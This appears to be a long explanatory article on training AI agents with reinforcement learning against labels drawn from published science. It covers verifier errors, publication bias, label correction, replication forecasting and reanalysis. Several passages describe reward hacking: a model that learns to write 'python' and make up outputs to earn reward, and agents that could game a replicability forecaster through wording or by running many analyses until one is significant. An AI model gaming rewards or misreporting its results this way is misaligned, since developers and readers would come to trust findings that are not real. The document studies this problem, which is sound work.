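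Llama-3.1-8B did much worse. Its accuracy on the same test fell to zero when 30% of questions had reversed rewards, although a J of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning. Lv and colleagues attribute this to its weaker reasoning ability.

The Qwen result is weaker evidence about published findings than it seems. In another experiment, the same model reached 70.21% when the reward only counted phrases such as "first, I need to" and ignored the answer. Much of the improvement must therefore have come from reasoning habits the model already had, which a very crude reward could bring out. Reasoning habits alone don't enable a model to work out whether a drug prevents atrial fibrillation.

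Errors in these experiments can also be less persistent than errors in papers. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to write code and, with a fixed probability, reversed all the test results for a question. The average score stayed within about one percentage point of the result without errors at error rates up to 20%, and within about two at 30%, though the confidence intervals allow larger losses. But they chose the errors again at random each time a question came up, so a question with the wrong reward on one pass would usually have the right one on the next. A wrong published label is wrong on every pass.

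### Errors a model can learn to trigger

An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. It is systematic if that probability also depends on something else about the question or answer, such as whether it contains a particular word.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models to add and subtract decimals, using either a perfect verifier or versions of it with deliberate faults. One fault gave full reward to any answer containing the word "python". Qwen3-1.7B-Base reached 85.6% accuracy with the perfect verifier but only 0.6% with this fault. The model had learned to write Python-like code and then make up the output.

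Rewarding the word "Certainly" did less damage, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model could open with that word and still do the sum properly. By comparison, random false positives at a rate of 50% left accuracy at 82.2%.

Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depended mainly on how often the model used the trigger before training, and on whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. If a common trigger went with wrong answers, training made those answers more common and accuracy collapsed. If it went with correct answers, accuracy rose for a while and then stalled, because nearly every answer earned full reward, which left the model nothing to learn from. A trigger the model never used had no effect, so Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which never wrote "python", trained normally.

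J measured before training can't predict these outcomes. A verifier that rewards the word "python" has a low false positive rate while the model rarely uses the word, but the rate climbs towards 100% as the model learns to use it.

Systematic false negatives were less dangerous because the models could learn to avoid them. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and its arithmetic kept improving.

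In another of their experiments, accuracy stalled when the verifier accepted near misses on both sides of the correct number. Results were worse when it accepted them on only one side, even though it then accepted fewer wrong answers. Published effect sizes are usually too large, so grading an agent on them may introduce a similar one-sided error.

### When the answer key is wrong

A false finding can look plausible to a model that has read it many times. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) created a comparable situation in mathematics by using a model's own wrong answers as labels. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. The wrong labels matched mistakes the model already tended to make, so it received about two and a half times as much reward on them as on correct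 labels. A high training reward is therefore not evidence that the labels are correct.

They also studied real mistakes by human annotators. In a sample of 600 questions that ask a model to write a database query, 62% had errors. Models trained on the original labels were 5 to 12% less accurate than models trained on corrected ones.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found models more tolerant of wrong labels. When it replaced correct labels in mathematics and science with the model's most frequent wrong answer, performance in most tests stayed close to normal with up to 30% of labels wrong. Tolerance again varied by model, and Llama learned the wrong labels almost as fast as the right ones.

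A wrong label can only reinforce an answer that the model gives. If the label is a gene name that the model never produces, every answer scores zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls such labels inactive, and calls a wrong label active if the model can produce it. In a yes/no question, almost any wrong label is active.

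Yang and colleagues also explain why models trained on partly wrong labels can still improve at first. Their explanation assumes that the correct answer starts out more likely than the wrong one, and that training on correctly labelled questions helps the model answer the others. Both assumptions are doubtful for a selective literature. The model may already favour the false finding, and learning to answer "yes" for real effects may make it more likely to answer "yes" for false ones. Their remedy, which replaces some labels with the model's own most common answer, could then reinforce the error.

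In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude that the structure of a verifier's errors matters more than their rate. They also point out that the evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Applying these results to published findings therefore takes some extrapolation.

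### A literature of 1,000 questions

Suppose a developer builds 1,000 yes/no questions from a field's literature, each about whether an effect exists. The published answer is "yes" for 900 of them and "no" for 100. Of these answers, 450 of the "yes" answers and 90 of the "no" answers are correct.

| | Published "yes" | Published "no" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect exists | 450 | 10 | 460 |
| No effect | 450 | 90 | 540 |

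The first two assumptions are close to the SCORE figures for the social sciences, where about 90% of claims were positive and the estimated PPV ranged from 43% to 75%. The accuracy of the "no" answers is a guess. The agent sees only the question and starts by answering "yes" and "no" equally often.

| Strategy | Reward earned | Answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Always say "yes" | 90% | 46% |
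| Always say "no" | 10% | 54% |
| Memorise every published answer | 100% | 54% |
| Always give the correct answer | 54% | 100% |

An agent that knew the truth about every question would earn much less than one that always said "yes".

J shows where training goes wrong. When no effect exists, the correct answer is "no", which earns reward on 90 of 540 questions (17%). The wrong answer, "yes", earns it on the other 83%, so J is −0.67. When an effect does exist, "yes" earns reward 98% of the time and "no" 2%, so J is +0.96. The average, weighted by the number of questions, is:

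0.46 × 0.96 − 0.54 × 0.67 ≈ +0.08

On the 540 questions where no effect exists, training pushes the agent towards wrong answers. A developer who knew only the average would miss this and expect slow improvement.

Measuring J during training could make things look even better. Once the agent says "yes" to everything, its correct answers earn reward 98% of the time and its wrong ones 83% of the time, so the measured J rises to about 0.145 even though accuracy has fallen from 50% to 46%.

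### Why more data does not remove the bias

In this example, 460 of the 1,000 labels are wrong. If those errors were random, J would be +0.08 whether or not an effect existed. An agent that could recognise similarities between questions would slowly learn which kinds of effect are real, because the correct label would be slightly more common for each kind.

Publication bias instead puts 450 of the 460 errors on the same answer, "yes", which makes the error systematic. "Yes" works rather like "python" in the arithmetic experiment. The agent uses it often from the start, and it is right slightly less often than the agent's average answer (46% compared with 50%). The damage is limited because "yes" is still right for every real effect.

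Adding more questions from the same literature would make the estimate more precise but would not reduce its bias. Going from 1,000 questions to 100,000 lowers the standard error of the share of published "yes" answers from about 0.9 percentage points to about 0.1. The estimate still centres on 90%, although 46% of the effects exist.

Rewording half the questions so that "no" is the positive finding wouldn't help much either. The agent could no longer earn 90% by repeating one word, but it could earn the same reward by assuming that every effect exists.

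### Correcting the labels

If the developer knows how often each kind of error occurs, a standard correction can remove the bias on average. Let a be the chance that the published label is "yes" when the effect exists, and b the chance that it is "yes" when it doesn't. Count "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. Then:

corrected label = (label − b) / (a − b)

The label averages a for real effects and b for nonexistent ones, so the corrected label averages 1 and 0 respectively. *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives a correction of this kind for a verifier's rewards, using its false positive and false negative rates.

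In the example, a is 450/460, or 0.978, and b is 450/540, or 0.833, so a − b is about 0.145. A published "yes" becomes 1.15 and a published "no" becomes −5.75. If the agent earns the corrected label for saying "yes", and 1 minus the corrected label for saying "no", the average rewards come out right:

- always "yes": 0.9 × 1.15 + 0.1 × (−5.75) = 0.46
- always "no": 0.9 × (−0.15) + 0.1 × 6.75 = 0.54

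The correction makes training much noisier, because dividing by 0.145 multiplies the variance of the labels by 1/0.145², or about 48. The 1,000 corrected labels give only as precise an estimate of the share of effects that are real as about 58 labels known to be right.

Even that assumes a and b are exact. If the developer estimated b as 0.80 instead of 0.833, the corrected labels would imply that 56% of the effects were real, not 46%. Calculating a and b also requires an estimate of how many published findings are true, so the correction can't supply that estimate.

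The correction in effect gives each published "no" about 9.6 times as much weight as each "yes", but any weight between 5 and 45 times would make the correct answer earn more on average than the wrong one, whether or not the effect exists. A developer with only rough values for a and b could still choose a weight in that range.

The correction has to come after the advantage calculation, which would otherwise cancel it. If six of the agent's answers to a question score 1.15 and two score −0.15, their advantages are +0.58 and −1.73, the same as with scores of 1 and 0. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) shows that this kind of correction is exact when training leaves out the division by σ, and approximate otherwise.

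The correction also can't identify which published findings are false. On any question with a published "yes", the agent still earns more for "yes" (1.15) than for "no" (−0.15), so an agent that memorises individual questions will repeat all 450 false findings. The correction helps only if the agent learns from features that questions share. For example, if one type of question involves only nonexistent effects, 17% of its published answers will be "no", compared with 2% for a type involving only real ones. The correction lets the agent learn from that difference, but there are few "no" answers to learn it from.

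Results from real training are mixed. Gupta and Joshi report gains of up to 6.7 points in mathematics from a correction that used estimated error rates. But a related correction failed, even with the true error rates, when the labels followed the model's own mistakes, a case closer to the problem here.

### If more or fewer positive findings are true

In the next table, only the share of published "yes" answers that are true changes from row to row. Always saying "yes" earns 90% of the reward in every row.

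| Published "yes" answers that are true | Accuracy of always saying "yes" | Average J | J where no effect exists | a − b | Increase in variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28% | −0.28 | −0.75 | 0.089 | 125-fold |
| 50% | 46% | +0.08 | −0.67 | 0.145 | 48-fold |
| 80% | 73% | +0.62 | −0.33 | 0.320 | 10-fold |

When 80% of the published positives are true, the average J looks good and the correction is much less demanding. But training still pushes the model toward the wrong answer on questions where no effect exists, because the literature contains 180 false positives and only 90 true nulls. J on those questions doesn't turn positive until more than 90% of the published positives are true.

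Publishing more null results would also make J positive on these questions. With half of the positives true, the literature would have to contain more than 450 true nulls.

### Where the model stops applying

The values of J in this example are averages over many questions. Each question has one fixed label, so its J is +1 if the label is right and −1 if it is wrong. J doesn't measure how well the agent can tell questions apart, which determines whether it ends up saying "yes" to everything or memorising the published answers.

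The effect of a wrong label also depends on what the agent already believes. If w is the share of the agent's answers that repeat a false finding, Rad and colleagues' equation for a single wrong label makes w change at a rate proportional to [w(1 − w)]^1.5. An agent that is evenly divided about the finding moves towards it about 12 times as fast as one that already repeats it 95% of the time. Wrong labels would therefore do the most damage on findings the agent had partly learned to doubt. If all its answers to a question agree, they get the same score and training changes nothing.

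A single pair of values for a and b is also unrealistic for a literature that mixes types of study. Candidate-gene and genome-wide studies have such different error rates that one correction for both would overcorrect one and undercorrect the other. The developer would need separate values for each type of study, and some types may have too few published null results to estimate them.

The calculation covers yes/no answers graded only against a published label. For numerical labels, the developer would need a model of how far published effects exceed the true ones. If part of the score depends on how the agent ran the experiment, as in Faraday's rubric, the developer would have to compare the total scores of honest and misleading runs.

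## Predicting which findings will replicate and weighting them

A single correction for a whole literature treats every published "yes" alike, although some are much more likely to be right than others. Forecasting each finding's chance of replicating from information in the paper is the easiest way to tell them apart, because a program can score thousands of papers in less time than a laboratory needs to repeat one experiment. A developer can then drop the doubtful findings, give them less weight, or replace their "yes" labels with probabilities. The scores help only if they separate findings that replicate from those that don't, and in recent tests they have done so modestly at best.

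### From a forecast to a label or a weight

If a forecaster gives the statin finding a 70% chance of being right, a developer might soften the label by awarding 0.7 points for "yes" and 0.3 for "no". The advantage calculation would cancel this change, as it did with the corrected labels earlier.

The developer can get around this by multiplying the advantages by a weight after calculating them, or by drawing a new label each time the question comes up, with a 70% chance of "yes". These have the same effect on average if:

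weight = 2q − 1

Here q is the probability that the published answer is right. A q of 0.7 gives a weight of 0.4, and a q of 0.5 gives a weight of zero, so the question has no effect on training. Below 0.5 the weight is negative, and training pushes the agent towards the opposite answer.

With a weight of 0.4, the agent learns more slowly but still ends up answering "yes" every time. To learn to express uncertainty, it has to answer with a probability. The reward could then be 1 − (agent's probability − q)², where q is the forecaster's probability, here 0.7. This reward is highest when the agent also answers 0.7. An agent trained this way also learns the forecaster's mistakes.

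Forecasters usually predict whether a finding will replicate, so q must be calculated with the earlier formula for converting a replication rate into a PPV. A finding with a 33% chance of replicating has about a 34% chance of being true if the replication would have 93% power, and about 49% if it would have 65% power. Using 0.33 directly as q would give a weight of −0.34 and train the agent to deny an effect that may well exist.

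### Human and machine forecasts in SCORE

The SCORE programme collected human forecasts for 3,000 papers in two ways. In the repliCATS project, groups discussed each paper and the organisers combined their estimates mathematically. In Replication Markets, participants answered surveys and traded assets whose value depended on whether a study replicated, so the price served as a probability. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives success rates of 76% for repliCATS and 78% for Replication Markets.

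Those figures come from whichever metric each method scored highest on. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* gives a median accuracy of 73% for Replication Markets (range 68 to 76%) and 68% for repliCATS (59 to 78%). The press release has the same two maximums with the names swapped, so one of the documents probably has them the wrong way round. Both methods had a median AUC of 0.76, meaning they would rank a random replicable claim above a random non-replicable one 76% of the time. But the researchers could check the forecasts against only 37 replications, so a 95% interval around 73% runs from roughly 59 to 87%.

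Machines did worse. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) tested three systems, which used methods such as simulating markets and analysing a paper's features and the structure of its argument. The systems, built to predict experts' assessments, matched the general spread of those assessments modestly well, but none could consistently tell replicable claims from the rest.

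In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) trained software traders on 402 replication outcomes and had them price 30 new claims from SCORE. Every price fell between 0.61 and 0.76, so the market predicted that every claim would replicate, but only 17 did. The prices give a Brier score of 0.249, about the same as predicting 50% for every claim. When human researchers joined the trading, the prices spread out and the average error fell in four of six fields, but the number of correct predictions dropped from 17 to 16.

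### An earlier model and its critics

Some earlier results looked better. Yang, Wu and Uzzi (2020), in *Estimating the deep replicability of scientific findings using human and artificial intelligence*, trained a model on papers with known replication outcomes and reported accuracy of 65 to 78%. For comparison, always predicting failure would have been right 64% of the time in the project that replicated 36% of 100 psychology studies.

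Most of the criticism concerned two later choices by the same researchers. In *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers*, Wu, Yang and Uzzi (2023) trained a model on 388 papers and used it to score more than 14,000 others. *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability* objects that the training sample was tiny and that many of the new papers came from very different journals and subfields. The researchers had tested a model trained on one subfield on papers from another, but all their training papers were prominent enough for someone to have tried to replicate them.

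Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023), in *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, found duplicate papers in the training data. Duplicates can inflate measured accuracy if copies of one paper land in both the training and test sets. They also found that predictions correlated with language style. Style doesn't determine whether an effect is real, but it might still help a forecaster if careful researchers write differently, though that association could easily change between fields.

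Simulating the original experiment with a language model avoids relying on style, but the evidence that it works is limited. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* tested this on 14 studies and highlights an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 77%. That score covers only the 11 studies for which the model gave usable answers, eight of which it predicted correctly. Predicting that all 11 would replicate would have scored 78%.

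### The Predicting Replicability Challenge

The best evidence on current methods comes from the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025), a public competition. Teams received hundreds of earlier replication outcomes for training. For each new claim, they got the text of the result, details of the article and, where available, the effect size and p-value. They scored each claim from 0 to 1 and could use any automated method, including language models and agents. In the first two rounds, the outcomes were unpublished SCORE replications, so nobody could look them up.

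| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Source of claims | SCORE | SCORE | Replicability Project: Health Behavior |
| Teams with a Brier score below 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Top-rated fifth that replicated | About 4 points above the bottom fifth | 78% | 61% |
| Bottom-rated fifth that replicated | | 33% | 29% |

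In Round 1, every team did better than random numbers, but none beat the baseline of answering 0.5 for every claim. The organisers then released the outcomes, which gave teams 132 more training examples from the same source as the Round 2 claims. All 15 teams beat the baseline in Round 2. *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, the organisers' preprint on these two rounds, reports that median accuracy rose from 51% to 63% and median AUC from 0.53 to 0.66.

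That was still below the AUC of the human forecasts, although the two were tested on different claims. The Center for Open Science noted that most of the scores for successful and failed claims still overlapped, and failed claims were scoring too high. It said automated prediction would become a viable way to evaluate research once Brier scores were consistently below 0.20. In April 2026 Brian Nosek, the Center's executive director, told The New York Times (2026) that AI was picking up some signal but "would have to get a lot more accurate to use on its own."

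In Round 3 the claims came from a different replication project, on health behaviour, and only eight teams beat the baseline.

Each team could submit up to three sets of scores, and these published results use whichever set had the lowest Brier score once the outcomes were known. Suppose a team's three sets are equally good and their scores vary independently by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best of the three will then score about 0.008 better, on average, than a set chosen in advance. A developer has to choose a forecaster before knowing the outcomes, and so should expect somewhat worse results than these. Even with this advantage, no team beat the baseline in Round 1.

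### Calibration and resolution

A Brier score has three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Uncertainty depends only on the share of claims that replicate, and is largest when half of them do. It was almost identical in the three rounds, at 0.249, 0.247 and 0.249. Calibration is how well the probabilities match the outcomes. When a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims it gives a 70% chance replicate. Resolution is how far the forecasts separate claims that are likely to replicate from those that aren't. A forecaster that gives every claim the average replication rate is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, so it can't help in choosing between labels.

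The replication rates in the table give a rough idea of how much resolution the teams achieved. Divide the Round 2 claims into the top fifth, the bottom fifth and the rest. The top group replicated 23 points more often than average and the bottom group 22 points less often, and the middle group must have been close to average. Resolution is the average squared distance from the overall rate:

0.2 × 0.23² + 0.2 × 0.22² ≈ 0.020

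Perfectly calibrated forecasts for these three groups would therefore score about 0.227. The same calculation for Round 3 gives a resolution of about 0.010 and a score of about 0.239, which is still better than 0.25.

A team could rank claims reasonably well and still fail to beat the baseline if its forecasts were poorly calibrated. The Center for Open Science suggests that teams may have anchored on the replication rates from the first two rounds, which were nearly 10 percentage points higher than the rate in Round 3. If every forecast is 10 points too high, the Brier score rises by 0.10², or 0.01, which would cancel nearly all the benefit of the ranking.

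The organisers also caution against drawing strong conclusions from 41 claims. Each team's top fifth contained only about eight claims, and every team rated the same 41, so the 61% figure is very uncertain. The organisers promised a fuller analysis for autumn 2026, but it does not appear to have come out by early December.

Still, a forecaster will probably lose some accuracy in a new field. *A metric of knowledge as information compression reflects reproducibility predictions*, a paper on biomedical experiments, notes that the study characteristics linked to replication in the social sciences explain only a modest amount of the variation and may not carry over to other fields. A developer who wants to score biology papers with a forecaster trained on psychology needs some biology replications to test it on.

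Part of the remaining error is unavoidable, because replications miss some real effects. In the earlier SCORE scenario where 75% of positive findings are true and replications have 65% power, a forecaster who knew exactly which effects were real would still have a Brier score of about 0.18. In the other scenario, with 52% true and 93% power, the same forecaster would score about 0.05. So a score of 0.20 could be close to the best possible or far from it. The outcomes themselves are also uncertain. According to *Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026), none of SCORE's thirteen criteria can reliably determine whether a replication succeeded at typical sample sizes.

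### Forecasting from the p-value

A much simpler method needs only the original p-value and an estimate of how large effects in the field usually are. Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, estimate the spread of true effects from published test results, allowing for publication bias. For each p-value, they then work out which true effects could have produced it and average, across those effects, the chance that a new study of the same size would be significant in the same direction.

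| Original p-value | Experimental economics | Psychology | Experimental social science |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 25% | 22% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 40% | 37% | 23% |
| 0.005 | 46% | 44% | 33% |
| p-value needed for an 80% chance | 0.00006 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 |

Publication bias affects how many results at each p-value are published. But if publication depends only on the p-value, this bias doesn't change how often a result with a given p-value would replicate.

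Vu and Faridani tested the formula on 70 studies that others had tried to replicate, after adjusting for the replications' larger samples. Its Brier score was 0.216, compared with 0.220 for prediction markets in which academics had traded on the same studies. The difference is too small to show that the formula is better, but it is far cheaper. The formula did better than the markets in economics (0.188 against 0.226) and worse in social science (0.217 against 0.190). Teams in the Challenge also had p-values for many claims and still failed to beat 0.25 in Round 1, so the formula may not do as well on other literatures. The formula would make a good baseline, since a more complicated forecaster that can't beat it isn't worth using.

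Replication probabilities need converting before they can be used as labels for whether an effect exists. In experimental economics, a result with a p-value of 0.05 has a 25% chance of replicating at the same sample size, but the chance that the true effect is close to zero is only 16%. (Vu and Faridani count an effect as close to zero if a study of that size would detect it less than 5% of the time.) Most of the expected failures would come from studies too small to detect a real effect, so a label of 0.25 for "the effect exists" would be far too low. In experimental social science, the same p-value leaves a 76% chance that the effect is close to zero, so the same conversion won't work for every field.

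### Keeping the top 200 of 1,000 findings

Suppose a developer has 1,000 published positive findings and a forecaster as good as those in the Challenge. A "doubtful" finding here is one that would fail to replicate.

| | Doubtful labels at Round 2 rates | Doubtful labels at Round 3 rates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all 1,000 | 450 (45%) | 540 (54%) |
| Drop the lowest-rated 200 | 316 of 800 (40%) | 398 of 800 (50%) |
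| Keep only the top-rated 200 | 44 of 200 (22%) | 78 of 200 (39%) |

A random 200 findings would include 90 doubtful labels at the Round 2 rate and 108 at the Round 3 rate, so a strict filter helps in both cases. But at the Round 2 rate, 550 of the 1,000 findings would replicate, and the strict filter discards 394 of them. A mild filter keeps most of the findings that would replicate but hardly reduces the share of doubtful labels.

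Another drawback of the strict filter is that all 200 remaining labels are "yes", so an agent that always says "yes" earns full reward. The filter has removed most of the wrong labels, but it hasn't added any examples of effects that don't exist. The developer would have to get those from elsewhere.

Soft labels keep all 1,000 findings, and the low-rated ones can teach the agent when to be doubtful. But soft labels need well-calibrated forecasts, whereas a filter needs only a good ranking. If every forecast is 10 points too high, the filter still keeps the same 200 findings, but every soft label is wrong. Soft labels make better use of the data when the type of study is familiar and there are recent replications to check against. Filtering is safer in a new field until the developer has replicated a random sample of findings and adjusted the forecasts to match.

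### Surprising findings and unknown authors

A forecaster will tend to give low scores to surprising findings. *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully* tested whether intuitive plausibility is related to replication by asking 233 people without a psychology PhD to predict whether 27 well-known findings would replicate. They were right 59% of the time, and 67% when they also saw how strong the original evidence was. Plausibility therefore helps predict replication, but a forecaster that relies on it will underrate some surprising findings that are true.

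Suppose 100 of the 1,000 findings are surprising and 30 of those are true. A filter that drops all 100 removes 70 wrong labels, but it also removes 30 true findings that may be the most valuable in the set, because a model is less likely to have guessed them already. An agent trained on the rest would learn that plausible claims are usually right, and might then reject its own unexpected results. Giving each surprising finding a soft label of 0.3 would keep it in the training data while marking it as uncertain.

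Filters can also favour particular authors and methods. Wu and colleagues' model gave higher scores to papers whose authors had more publications and citations, and lower scores to experiments than to other studies. A filter based on those scores would drop more work by newcomers and favour observational studies, in which researchers record what happens without assigning treatments.

That preference is risky because a biased result can replicate. If healthier patients are more likely to take statins, many hospitals could find less atrial fibrillation among statin users even if the drug did nothing. A good forecaster would predict that the comparison will replicate, but the label "statins reduce atrial fibrillation" would still be wrong. For causal questions, the developer needs to check the study design separately.

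Forecasts can also help decide which findings to test. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues) used a market to select studies for replication. A developer could similarly test findings that matter to many training questions and whose forecast chance of replicating is near 50%, and could keep surprising claims in the pool instead of deleting them.

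### Writing to please the forecaster

*ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability* warns that authors could easily game a model that relies on a paper's text. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good when people make decisions based on it. If cautious wording raises the score, authors can add it without changing the experiment.

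An agent could learn this faster than human authors if its reward included the forecaster's score for its own reports. The score would then act as a verifier with systematic errors, and a favoured writing style could work like the word "python" in the arithmetic experiment. Training would reinforce whatever wording scored well, even if the agent did not intend to deceive.

Leaving the text out of the forecast would not solve the problem. In Vu and Faridani's method, moving a p-value from just above 0.05 to just below it hardly changes the forecast, so there is little to gain from nudging a result across that threshold. But lowering the p-value from 0.05 to 0.005 raises the forecast in experimental economics from 25% to 46%. An agent that tries 200 independent analyses of a nonexistent effect has a 63% chance of getting at least one p-value below 0.005. Their model doesn't account for this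 kind of search. It was well calibrated on papers by human researchers, who seldom have time for 200 analyses, but it could be badly wrong about papers by agents.

A forecaster is safest to use on papers written before it existed, and when its scores don't affect any reward for the agent's own reports. If the developer later wants to train on papers written by agents, it should give the forecaster a log of every analysis the agent ran, recorded by the system rather than the agent. The developer should also replicate a random sample of the highest-rated papers from time to time. If their replication rate falls while their scores stay high, authors or agents have probably learned to get high scores without producing more reliable findings.

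## Rerunning analyses to check published claims

When the original data are available, a person or a coding agent can check a finding by rerunning the analysis, which costs far less than a new experiment. A rerun can expose coding mistakes and conclusions that depend on one particular analysis, but not results that arose by chance in the original sample, because it uses the same sample.

The procedure has four steps:

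1. Get the data and, if possible, the authors' code, and write down the exact claim.
2. Rerun the reported analysis and compare the numbers with the paper's.
3. Run other analyses that a competent researcher could defend, for example with different control variables or a different rule for excluding outliers.
4. Compare the conclusion and the effect size separately, since a reanalysis can agree with the paper on one and not the other.

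### Getting the same numbers again

Most papers can't be checked by rerunning their analyses because their data aren't available. As part of SCORE, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, sampled 600 papers published from 2009 to 2018 in 62 journals. Only 144 papers (24%) had available data, and the team reconstructed datasets for another 38. It assessed 143 of these 182 papers. Results matched precisely for 53.6% of those assessed and at least approximately for 73.5%. The team confirmed the exact results of about 13% of all 600 papers, mainly because it had no data for most of the others.

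An approximate match meant an effect within 15% of the original effect or a p-value within 0.05 of the original p-value. A p-value that moved from 0.04 to 0.08 would pass, although the result would no longer be significant. A developer who uses yes/no labels should therefore check separately whether the conclusion holds.

Access to data varies widely by field. Saunders reports in *Half the Building Is Still Standing (Or, On Nature's SocSci Replication Piece)* that 54% of SCORE authors in political science made data available, compared with 2.9% in education. If a developer kept only labels that had passed a rerun, the training set would include very little education research, even though education had the highest replication rate in SCORE (on just 13 papers).

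Missing files also explain most failures in political science. *Scaling Reproducibility* used an AI-assisted workflow to rerun 3,382 statistical models from 384 studies in the field's three top journals. The share of fully reproducible papers rose from 29.6% before the journals adopted the DA-RT transparency policy to 79.8% afterwards. Where the authors' files were accessible, the workflow reproduced 237 of 251 papers (94.4%).

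Human checkers make mistakes too. In *The reliability of replications*, teams with the original code matched the sign and significance of 95.7% of results, compared with 89.3% for teams that had only a description of the methods and results. For exact matches to two decimal places, the rates were 76.9% and 48.1%. A mismatch is therefore a reason to check again before changing a label.

### Code that runs but is wrong

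A result that matches exactly can also be wrong, because rerunning faulty code repeats the error. The Institute for Replication, which recruits teams of researchers to rerun published work, examined 110 articles from 12 leading economics and political science journals that require authors to share data and code. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur, 2026) reports that 85% of the results were reproducible, yet the teams found coding errors in about 25% of the studies. Some of these errors were serious, such as large numbers of duplicated observations or a mislabelled treatment variable.

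Finding such errors requires reading the code or writing it again. Teams recoded 23 analyses in different software and found major differences in three and minor differences in ten. The true error rate is probably above 25%, since only about 30% of the papers supplied both the raw data and the code that cleaned it.

Brodeur treats the reproducibility rate as a possible upper bound because most teams chose their own papers and few journals enforce data sharing this strictly.

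### Other defensible analyses

A result can be free of errors and still depend on choices that other researchers would have made differently. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) reports SCORE's test of this. For each of 100 studies, at least five analysts received the original data behind one claim and tested the claim in the way they thought best, which produced 504 reanalyses in total.

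Of these, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. Effect sizes agreed much less often. Only 34% came within 0.05 of the original on Cohen's d, a standardised effect size. Widening the tolerance to 0.20 raised this to 57%.

All the analysts reached the original conclusion for 34 of the 100 claims, and a majority did for 80. If every reanalysis had the same 74% chance of agreeing with the original conclusion, five would all agree with it for only about 22% of claims, so some claims must be more robust than others. A developer could store the share of analysts who agreed with each claim instead of a pass or fail. That share is not the probability that the claim is true, because all the analysts used the same data.

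Nearly half of the conclusions from experiments had unanimous support, compared with less than a third of those from observational studies. The analysts' self-rated statistical expertise made no clear difference. The project had removed papers whose original analysis failed to reproduce, and the analysts could read the original article, which may have steered them towards its methods. Both would raise agreement, although some analysts may have wanted to find something new, which would lower it.

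The Institute for Replication's teams got a similar overall figure using a different method. They changed particular parts of the published analyses, and 72% of the significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction, though the rate depended on what they changed.

| What the teams changed | Estimates that stayed significant in the same direction |
|---|---|
| Control variables | 78% |
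| Main independent variable (the supposed cause) | 78% |
| Estimation method | 76% |
| Sample, for example by excluding outliers | 64% |
| Dependent variable (the outcome) | 45% |

More experienced teams found results to be less robust. Brodeur takes this to mean that they were better at spotting weak results. If so, an inexperienced checker, human or AI, would accept too many of them.

Reanalysis removes little of the inflation in published effect sizes. In the Institute's project, the median reanalysed effect was 99% of the published one. In SCORE's robustness project, the median Cohen's d fell from 0.43 to 0.35. In SCORE's replications, the median correlation fell by more than half. The projects covered different papers, but we should expect a gap like this between reanalysis and replication. If a study was published because its sample happened to show a large effect, most analyses of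 that sample will show a large effect too, so a numerical label can be much too high even when every rerun supports it.

### One false claim through three checks

Suppose a paper claims that listening to music while revising raises exam scores. The researchers randomly assigned 100 students to revise with music and 100 to revise in silence. The music group averaged 68 points and the silent group 65, with a standard deviation of 10. In fact, music has no effect on scores. By luck, more of the students in the music group had slept well before the exam, and nobody recorded sleep.

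| Check | Difference in points | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction: rerun the authors' code | 3.0 | 0.035 | Pass |
| Robustness: adjust for age and sex | 2.9 | 0.04 | Pass |
| Robustness: drop the five highest and lowest scores in each group | 2.7 | 0.04 | Pass |
| Replication: test 800 new students | 0.2 | 0.78 | Fail |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Every analysis of the original data includes the students who slept well, and running a thousand more would not change which group each student was in.

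The outcome would differ if the claim were false for another reason. If a cleaning script had counted some of the best students twice, the authors' code would still give 3.0 points, but a checker who wrote new code from the raw data could find the duplicates. If the authors had recorded marks in five subjects and reported only the one with a significant difference, a reanalysis of all five would probably show that the result was fragile. If they had recorded sleep, adjusting for it could have removed the effect.

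Bias in a study's design can survive all three checks, as it could if healthier patients were more likely to take statins.

### Language models as reanalysts

*Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could do this work. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 the claim, the paper and the data for 180 SCORE studies, but not the original analysis code. The model wrote and ran its own analysis five separate times for each study. The researchers then averaged the effect sizes and took the majority conclusion.

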